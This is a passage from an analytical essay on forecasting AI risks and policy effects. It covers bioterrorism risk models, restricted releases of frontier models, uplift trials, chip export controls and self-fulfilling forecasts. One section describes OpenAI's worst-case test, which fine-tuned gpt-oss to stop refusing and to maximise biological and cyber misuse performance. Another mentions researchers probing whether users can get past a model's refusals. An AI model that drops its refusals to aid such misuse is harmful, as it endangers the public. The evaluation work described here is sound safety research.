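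Several other abilities in the survey raised the experts' forecasts by about as much as the virology test did. We would expect this if respondents took each ability as a sign of the same rapid progress. But it could also happen if each ability removed a similar obstacle for attackers, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the rise is causal.

Forecasters can isolate the causal part by building a model of how attacks happen and changing only the inputs that AI would affect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. Multiplying these estimates gives an annual risk of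 an epidemic of about 0.15%.

Righetti then supposes that AI helps an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan. He raises the shares of people who could succeed and who would try, and leaves the other quantities unchanged. The risk rises to about 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work. The experts' median estimate was 0.1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.6%.

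The two calculations differ only in whether they include the AI abilities, so the result is an effect forecast. Righetti's risk estimate rises about sevenfold and the reviewers' sixfold, compared with fivefold in the survey. This makes it at least plausible that AI abilities could cause an increase as large as the survey's experts gave. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti also worked on the survey and the two studies cover different attackers and abilities. His ranges are also very wide, at 0.02–1.4% without the AI abilities and 0.15–13% with them.

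Righetti's result compares a world in which people can use these abilities without further safeguards with a world in which nobody has them. It still doesn't measure the effect of releasing one model, because a company making that decision also needs to know what people could do with the models they already have.

### Testing a model before publishing its weights

OpenAI tried to measure this directly before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier developers had mostly tested whether the released version of a model refused dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so those tests may miss what a determined attacker could do.

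The OpenAI researchers therefore trained versions of gpt-oss as an attacker might, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on tests related to biological and cyber misuse. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then compared the altered models with open-weight models that anyone could already download, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

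Overall, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests. In biology it was about level with the best existing open-weight models or slightly ahead of them, and in cybersecurity the extra training helped little. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

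This method estimates the most that an attacker could do with the new model, subtracts what the attacker can already do, and treats the remainder as the added risk. The researchers didn't retrain the rival models for misuse, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and may have overestimated the added risk. But a real attacker might find better training data or tools than the researchers did, in which case they underestimated what gpt-oss could do. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to release the model.

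A model weaker than o3 could still raise the risk substantially. OpenAI had classed o3 as below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could significantly help novices create known threats. Yet o3 matched the top virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the survey's experts had associated that result with a fivefold rise in risk. In outside tests by SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. Either the experts read too much into the virology test or OpenAI's threshold was too high. We can't determine which by comparing gpt-oss with other models, because that measures only the difference between them.

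Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more capable than they were before it, every developer can report a small added risk, but attackers end up 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the added risk.

A developer still needs something like Righetti's model to convert test scores into probabilities of harm, and that conversion needs evidence about how much AI helps real people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a laboratory trial with novices, notes that forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak.

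### How much time does withholding buy?

If a company doesn't publish its weights, somebody else will probably publish an equally capable model later. The usual estimate of the delay is the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

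The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on whole networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

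Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag has grown slightly, while AISI's has shrunk. Both could be right, since Epoch AI's covers general ability and AISI's covers only cybersecurity. AISI's estimate for 2026 also rests on just two open models. The post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size. If so, the real lag could be closer to eight months than the four Epoch AI estimates.

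These lags are measured backwards from the open model, so they can understate how long a particular closed model will stay ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains one version of the method, which takes an open model's score and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, and a new one scores 110 in June. An open model that scores 101 in October is four months behind by this method, because the June model was the first closed one to reach 101. But the open model is still nine points short of the June model, and nobody yet knows when an open model will reach 110.

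Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open-weight developers improve at the pace OpenAI did over that period, they will need about eight and a half months to reach today's best closed models. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

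A company has at least three options. It can publish the model's weights, offer the model to everyone through a service it controls, or offer that service only to selected users. The benefit of withholding depends on which two options are compared. Suppose open models will catch up in six months whatever the company does. Keeping the weights closed then delays uncontrolled use by six months. Restricting the service to selected users doesn't extend that delay, but it stops other people from misusing the service during those six months. This adds little if the service's safeguards would have stopped them anyway.

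The calculation changes if the lag depends on release policy. Developers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a method called distillation. If open-weight developers rely on this, they catch up faster when the more capable model is widely available. Suppose they need four months with access to it and seven without. Restricting access then delays uncontrolled use by three months, but a forecaster who applied the usual four-month lag to both options would predict no delay.

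The results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are weak evidence of this. AISI and its US counterpart tested it together, and The Decoder reports that it set a new record for open models on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading US models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. US companies restrict their models' most dangerous cyber abilities, so a rival training on those models' answers may have few examples of these abilities to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into cybersecurity.

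The lag also depends on developers' willingness to publish model weights. OpenAI advanced the open frontier slightly when it released gpt-oss. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the lag would grow even if their models kept improving. Epoch AI's data already include several Alibaba models that the public can use only through an interface. Using a lag measured in 2026 as a forecast is therefore a trend projection, which assumes that developers will keep releasing models as they do now.

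An open-weight model that catches up with a closed one in ability may also be cheaper to use. AISI found that on tasks both models could solve reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers who gain an ability through an open model may be able to use it about 45 times as often for the same money, and the developer cannot monitor or ban them. AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models, including privacy, low cost and safety research that requires access to the weights.

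### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme. As Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company claimed that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's decision rested on forecasts that other developers would soon have similar models and that defenders with early access would fix important software before attackers could exploit it.

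The first forecast came true quickly for closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. It adds that AISI then concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's partners were therefore largely alone in having a model of this strength for about two weeks. Defenders may have kept an advantage for longer, since GPT-5.5 came with safeguards against misuse and completing the same simulation doesn't show that two models are equally capable.

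For open models, adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to the announcement date gives a range from early August to early November 2026. Using the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 instead gives late December. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June an AISI official put the lag at five to seven months and said open models could soon match Mythos on cyber. Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, was a natural candidate to do so. Its distance from the leading US models suggests that early August was too early, although those models may have been stronger than Mythos Preview.

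The second forecast is much harder to check. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, which shows that defenders wanted access. The number of flaws found is also encouraging, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and many of those flaws might never have been exploited. If there are few serious attacks in 2026, that might be because the restricted release prevented others, or because attackers would not have used the model effectively even with access.

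If more organisations qualified for the programme than Anthropic could admit at once, it could have learned more by drawing lots for who joined first and then comparing how many serious flaws attackers exploited in each group. This would have measured how much early access helped defenders, but not what attackers would have done after a general release, because most attackers would still have lacked the model.

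Later models have followed the same pattern. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, with the goal of opening access more broadly, and Mythos 5.1 also remains limited. Outsiders may find it harder to check the company's reasons in future. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

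### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities instead of the whole model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classed the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the model's full abilities.

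This approach gives the public most of the model's benefits, but it depends on a forecast that users won't get past the refusals. Outside researchers can test that forecast by trying to do so. The approach could also affect the lag differently, because rivals can learn from Astra's answers on most subjects but not from answers it refuses to give. Open models might therefore catch up in general ability sooner than in cybersecurity.

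It is too early to know, since four to seven months after Astra's release is January to April 2027. OpenAI also plans to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards over time. Each step will need its own forecast, because the models available elsewhere will have changed by then.

### When will a government restrict a release?

The LEAP panel has instead forecast when a government will restrict an AI system's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

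Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The order didn't count for LEAP's question because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone asking whether governments would interfere with access to AI models would still call the order a clear case, so the forecast is useful only to readers who know the exact question.

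LEAP's figures are estimates of P(a) in the averaging formula. A developer can use them to plan, for example by preparing evidence that a regulator might ask for, but a government can't use them to tell whether a restriction would do any good.

The panellists disagreed about what Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos implied for the timing of a government restriction, which shows how hard even P(a) is to judge. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived, while those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves. A government could accept either argument without learning whether withholding Mythos had made anyone safer.

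To estimate the effect of blocking a release, LEAP would have to ask a different pair of questions about a particular model whose test results are already known. One would ask for the chance of a major cyberattack within a year if a government blocks the release, and the other for the chance if the government allows it. Stating the test results in both questions would keep forecasters from assuming that the model is more dangerous if the government blocks it.

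## How accurate have forecasts of effects been?

Forecasts of a national policy's effects are hard to score because nobody sees the same country both with and without the policy. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to form two similar groups, only one of which gets the treatment.

People have forecast the results of at least two randomised trials of AI help, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with experienced programmers. They have also forecast the effects of the US allowing sales of advanced chips to China. That decision wasn't randomised, but enough is now known about deliveries to check part of the forecasts.

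### Novices in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

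Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

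The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Each figure in the last column is the difference between two medians, so the figure for all 77 can be larger than the figures for two of the groups.

The forecast of a 27% success rate in the group with AI was clearly too high. It implied about 21 successes, and there were four. Forecasts of AI's effect are harder to judge because only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with a true effect between a 10-percentage-point reduction in the success rate and a 7-point increase. That range excludes the 15-point increase implied by the overall medians and narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 8 points.

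The same forecast looks better when measured as a ratio. The medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25, and the trial's results are compatible with any ratio between 0.24 and 2.62. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from these three tasks and two others, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, and its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. But participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but not enough for many people to finish.

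Which group forecast best also depends on the measure. The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists did worst. But the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33 (40/30), which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. The virologists apparently overestimated beginners in general more than they overestimated AI. The groups were too small for firm conclusions. None of the institute's tests found a statistically significant difference between groups, although the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in over three-quarters of its resampled datasets.

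The trial was also so small that it would have found a significant difference less than half the time if the superforecasters had been exactly right about both groups.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters, who now knew the results, again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

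A small revision is reasonable because the trial tested the models of 2025, and those of 2028 may be much better. The institute's definition of an outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, which could happen without any novice using AI. The 15 most accurate forecasters of the trial lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.18% to 0.10%, so accuracy about the trial was associated with only slightly lower estimates of the risk. Across all 77 forecasters, the middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Most of that disagreement must be about things the trial didn't test, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often an attempt would start an epidemic.

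The result bears on the 2025 biorisk survey, in which experts associated a fivefold rise in risk with a virology test score that OpenAI's o3 soon reached. A few months later, leading models did not measurably help beginners finish the work. This suggests that the experts overestimated the risk implied by that score, at least for untrained attackers. People who already have laboratory skills might gain more from the models' advice.

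The forecasters also predicted the results of future repeats of the trial. After they learned the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast of 7% for success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 models, but they now expect slow improvement and could be underestimating later models.

### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task, rather than for each developer, then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

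For a task that would take an hour without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows.

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | about 37 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts | about 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | about 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | about 48 minutes |
| Measured result | about 71 minutes |

On average, all three groups predicted that AI would shorten the work, but it lengthened the work by 19%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had shortened their work by 20%.

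The same developers were fairly good at predicting how long individual tasks would take, but not how AI would change those times. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so the developers would have looked competent if Becker and colleagues had checked only that measure. This is direct evidence for a problem raised earlier about FutureSearch's AI forecaster, that a good record of predicting what will happen doesn't establish skill at predicting effects.

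The developers may not have learned from experience because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way. In Active Site's laboratory, participants with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The novices with AI could see themselves failing, whereas a developer who finishes a task has no such sign that something went wrong.

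The outside experts had detailed information about the projects and the developers, but little financial reason to study it. METR offered most of them $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, where the error was the difference between their predicted ratio of times and the measured one, so an expert whose ratio was off by 0.1 lost only 50 cents. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum makes the scoring rule improper, though it affects the payment only when the error is greater than 1.

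The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code AI generated. Becker and colleagues think AI could substantially speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to help even in the setting they studied.

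METR's later estimates point towards a speed-up, but they are weak evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, instead describes the estimate for the original developers in METR's February 2026 follow-up as essentially unchanged. It adds that METR warned of selection effects and called the much weaker result for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence".

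Selection effects could hide a large speed-up. Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing, so the average saving is 20%. If everyone in the first half refuses to join a trial that would sometimes forbid them to use AI, the trial will find no saving. This problem grows as AI becomes more useful, because more people refuse to work without it. A real speed-up in 2026 wouldn't make the original forecasts right, because they were about the tools of early 2025.

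An employer deciding whether to buy AI coding tools would need to forecast more than the time each developer spends. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers. Individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. Nobody randomised those teams, so AI may not have caused all of the growth.

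### Nvidia's H200 chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips at the time, but better than any chip Chinese companies could make. Shortly before the announcement, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which forecast how such sales would affect the US lead in compute.

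Its calculation comes down to a ratio:

R = U / (D + S + E)

U is the computing power that the United States gains from chips produced in 2026. China gains D from its own production, S from smuggling and E from permitted exports.

To estimate E, the Institute for Progress began with the amount Chinese buyers would spend and allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies. A training cluster of H200s provides about 70% as much computing power per dollar as one built from Nvidia's B300, then its flagship chip. The institute then converted all the chips into a common unit. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, compared with about 5,000 trillion for a B300, so it counts as 0.4 of a B300. If US companies learn to train and run models with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 supports and the H200 does not, each B300 counts three times as much and the H200 falls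 to 0.13 of a B300. Some scenarios also reduce U, because factories that make H200s for China have less capacity for newer chips.

With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China. With unrestricted exports, the ratio would fall to between about 1.2 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, cited the institute's estimate that China would probably buy more than two million chips over the next year without restrictions.

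The government imposed restrictions, so the condition for those forecasts was not met. A rule of January 2026 required a licence for each sale and capped shipments of each chip at half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calculated that the cap allowed Nvidia to ship 850,000 H200s, since it had sold about two million, roughly 85% of them to US customers. Adding a similar chip from AMD brought the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, over twice what CNAS expected China to produce in 2026. In March, the Institute for Progress (2026) put the maximum at one million chips, which "if fulfilled" would give Chinese laboratories about four times as many as China could make.

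Actual deliveries were far smaller. Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his description included Hong Kong as well as the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August.

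By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing had not approved large imports because it didn't want to rely more on US technology. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

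### Permission and delivery

A forecast about H200 exports to China can be wrong about how many chips will arrive or what they will do. Suppose China makes the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, as CNAS estimated, and that without exports the United States would gain 30 times as much computing power as China. If China receives all 900,000 permitted chips, its supply rises to 1.29 million and the ratio falls to about 9. If only five companies receive chips, 10,000 each, its supply rises to 440,000 and the ratio falls to about 27.

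Both results calculate the effect of each delivered chip in the same way and differ only in the number of chips delivered. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against assuming that permission leads to large deliveries, but they hardly test the claim that large deliveries would shrink the US lead. They are even weaker evidence about whether a smaller US lead in compute would produce better Chinese models, which the ratio doesn't measure.

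The Institute for Progress knew that Beijing might interfere, as its December report noted that Chinese regulators had banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips. The institute expected the H200 to be different because China had no equivalent and hadn't restricted it, so companies would have a strong incentive to buy. The companies did want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, around three times the price a year earlier. But the institute wrongly assumed that Beijing would let the companies buy them.

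CNAS had better information in January, when Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. It described this resistance but didn't turn it into a probability. Suppose an analyst had given Beijing a 30% chance of admitting all 900,000 chips and a 70% chance of admitting only 50,000. Expected deliveries would then have been

0.3 × 900,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 305,000

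or about a third of the ceiling. A government that worries mainly about the worst case still needs the ceiling, because once it has granted permission, it has left the decision to Beijing. But one that wants to weigh the likely cost of the sales against the revenue needs the expected number.

METR's trial also measured the effect of permission, since the developers could choose not to use AI when it was allowed. They used it in about 84% of the permitted tasks that the researchers checked on screen recordings, so permission usually led to use. For the H200, whether permission led to use also depended on the Chinese government. Its reaction is part of the policy's total effect, and it mattered more than any technical detail in the calculation.

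Deliveries to the mainland also don't fully measure what Chinese companies gained. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. A Chinese company can train models in a data centre abroad, so those chips might still count towards China's computing power.

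The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. That total includes other chips of the same generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Even at $11,500 each, the price the Institute for Progress gives for a weaker chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 210,000 chips. Kessler had also said in July that very few H200s had reached Hong Kong or the mainland. If the stockpile contains 600,000 chips, many must have been sold in another period or through buyers elsewhere.

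The comparison could still change if Beijing allowed the stockpile into China. The country would gain more H200-equivalents at once than CNAS expected it to make in all of 2026, and an analyst who had forecast large deliveries would have been wrong mainly about the date.

### From three cases to larger policies

In each case, prominent forecasts gave too much weight to what people could do with a technology and too little to what would stop them. In the laboratory, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The developers' AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and Chinese companies did not have permission to import.

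Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI abilities, which they have underestimated. Most participants in the biorisk survey expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, several years too late. The two mistakes can cancel out in an unconditional forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of gaining some ability by next year and thinks the ability would cause 10 units of harm, for an expected harm of 2. If AI is actually certain to gain the ability but it would cause only 2 units of harm, the expected harm is also 2. The forecaster's unconditional estimate is correct, but a government that used the conditional estimate of 10 would overestimate by a factor of five the benefit of preventing the ability.

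Three cases can't show how common such mistakes are. Surprising results attract attention, so forecasts that turned out well are probably easier to overlook. Cutting every forecast of a policy's effect by a standard amount would also be wrong, because the errors differed greatly in size, and METR's trial found a slowdown where forecasters expected a speedup.

The trials show that people can misjudge an effect even under favourable conditions. The forecasters knew the treatment and how researchers would measure the outcome, and nobody outside the trial could respond in a way that changed the result. Someone forecasting the effect of a compute cap has to anticipate years of responses by companies and other governments, and even a perfect forecast of Active Site's trial would be little evidence that they could do so. The H200 case is closer to such a policy, but it is only one case, and the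 error concerned one government's decision.

### Practice in simulated worlds

Researchers can observe what happens with and without a decision by running a simulated world twice. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, based a programme on this idea, called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. IARPA defines a counterfactual forecast as a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances. Intelligence analysts make such forecasts when they review a failure and conclude that another method would have avoided it. According to IARPA, nobody had previously studied systematically how to improve this kind of reasoning.

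An IARPA programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA says the programme helped analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a given date. But its description gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well the participants did or which methods helped them.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a similar, more recent test that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop rival civilisations. Forecasters receive a report on a game in progress and answer questions about its future. The program then continues the game and scores their answers. For questions about effects, it creates paired worlds that differ by an intervention. Suppose one player attacks a neighbour in 1,000 continuations of the same game and refrains in another 1,000. If the neighbour collapses in 400 of the first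 set and 250 of the second, the attack raises the chance of collapse by about 15 percentage points. A researcher can score a forecast of that difference directly.

Testing forecasters on simulated interventions in the game Freeciv avoids the confounding that makes real policies hard to study, and it can produce as many examples as researchers want, including rare disasters. But Freeciv has fixed rules that a forecaster can learn, and skill at the game may not carry over to predicting how the Chinese government will respond to an export licence. Researchers could test for carryover by asking the same people to forecast both simulated interventions and the results of real trials like Active Site's, then checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the other.

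## Can a forecast stay correct when people react to it?

Unlike a forecast of a laboratory trial, a published forecast of AI risk may change what it predicts, because governments, companies and rival states can read it and respond. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew a similar contrast between the natural and the social world. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. In his imaginary example, set in 1932, depositors at the sound Last National Bank hear such a rumour and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank insolvent.

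Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and makes itself true. For probabilities, a broader definition works better. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating, or what Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", if publishing it makes it less likely to. Merton also warned that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. A good track record therefore can't show that a forecaster only predicted events and didn't help cause them.

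### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Let p be the published probability of some event, and let f(p) be the probability that results once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is self-consistent if

p = f(p)

Suppose the risk of some AI disaster is 40% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. The government is more likely to act when the published risk is higher, and its chance of acting is 2p, up to a maximum of 1. For forecasts up to 50%, the resulting risk is

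f(p) = 40% − 30% × 2p = 40% − 0.6p

If a forecaster ignores the government's reaction and publishes 40%, the government has an 80% chance of acting, which lowers the risk to 16%. If the published forecast is 10%, the government has only a 20% chance of acting, and the risk is 34%. Setting the forecast p equal to the resulting risk f(p) gives 1.6p = 40%, so 25% is the only forecast that matches the risk it produces. At that forecast, the government has a 50% chance of acting.

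In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern speculated that people's reactions would always invalidate public forecasts. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024), two studies from 1954 refuted him. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a correct public forecast can exist in a model of how prices form. Herbert Simon showed the same for elections in which voters respond to published polls by favoring the leading candidate or the one behind.

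If publishing a forecast p for a single event makes the event's probability f(p), the forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p. On a graph of f(p) against p, this happens where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is negative, or above it at p = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. If the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many probabilities at once.

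More than thirty years later, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that in his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

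Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to know f to find it. Suppose the government's chance of acting is 2p, but the forecaster believes it is p. The forecaster will then calculate a self-consistent forecast of about 31%, and publishing it will produce a risk of about 22%. A forecaster who understands the technology perfectly can still be nine points off after misjudging how likely the government is to act.

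### Two correct forecasts, or none

A rival country is deciding whether to race to build more powerful AI. If the published forecast of a race is below 40%, the country will expect others to hold back and will race with probability 10%. If the forecast is 40% or higher, it will race with probability 90%. Publishing a forecast of either 10% or 90% would therefore make that forecast correct, so whoever publishes it in effect chooses whether a race is likely. Merton gives an older example in which two nations believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's preparations until they are at war.

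The fixed-point theorem guarantees a self-consistent forecast when the curve is continuous. It doesn't apply to this example, because the curve jumps from 10% to 90% at a forecast of 40%. A discontinuous curve can still have self-consistent forecasts, and this one has two.

A jump in the other direction can leave no correct forecast. Suppose the government from the first example always acts when the published risk is at least 25% and never acts otherwise. Any forecast below 25% then produces a risk of 40%, and any forecast of 25% or more produces a risk of 10%, so no published number can be correct. A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* treats such cases as unusual, giving the example of a friend who sets out to thwart your prediction of his running time. But regulators often like fixed thresholds. Abaluck's plan, in which a regulator steps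 in when the forecast risk passes a set level, avoids this problem by using a forecast of the risk if the company continues with its planned work.

Uncertainty about the threshold can make a correct forecast possible again. If the forecaster thinks the threshold could lie anywhere between 15% and 35%, the chance of action rises gradually with the forecast, so the forecaster's estimate of the risk also changes gradually instead of jumping. If the forecast is 25%, the chance of action is one half and the estimated risk is also 25%. This forecast matches what the forecaster believes, but once the threshold is known, the risk will turn out to have been either 10% or 40%.

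### Learning from the forecast's own results

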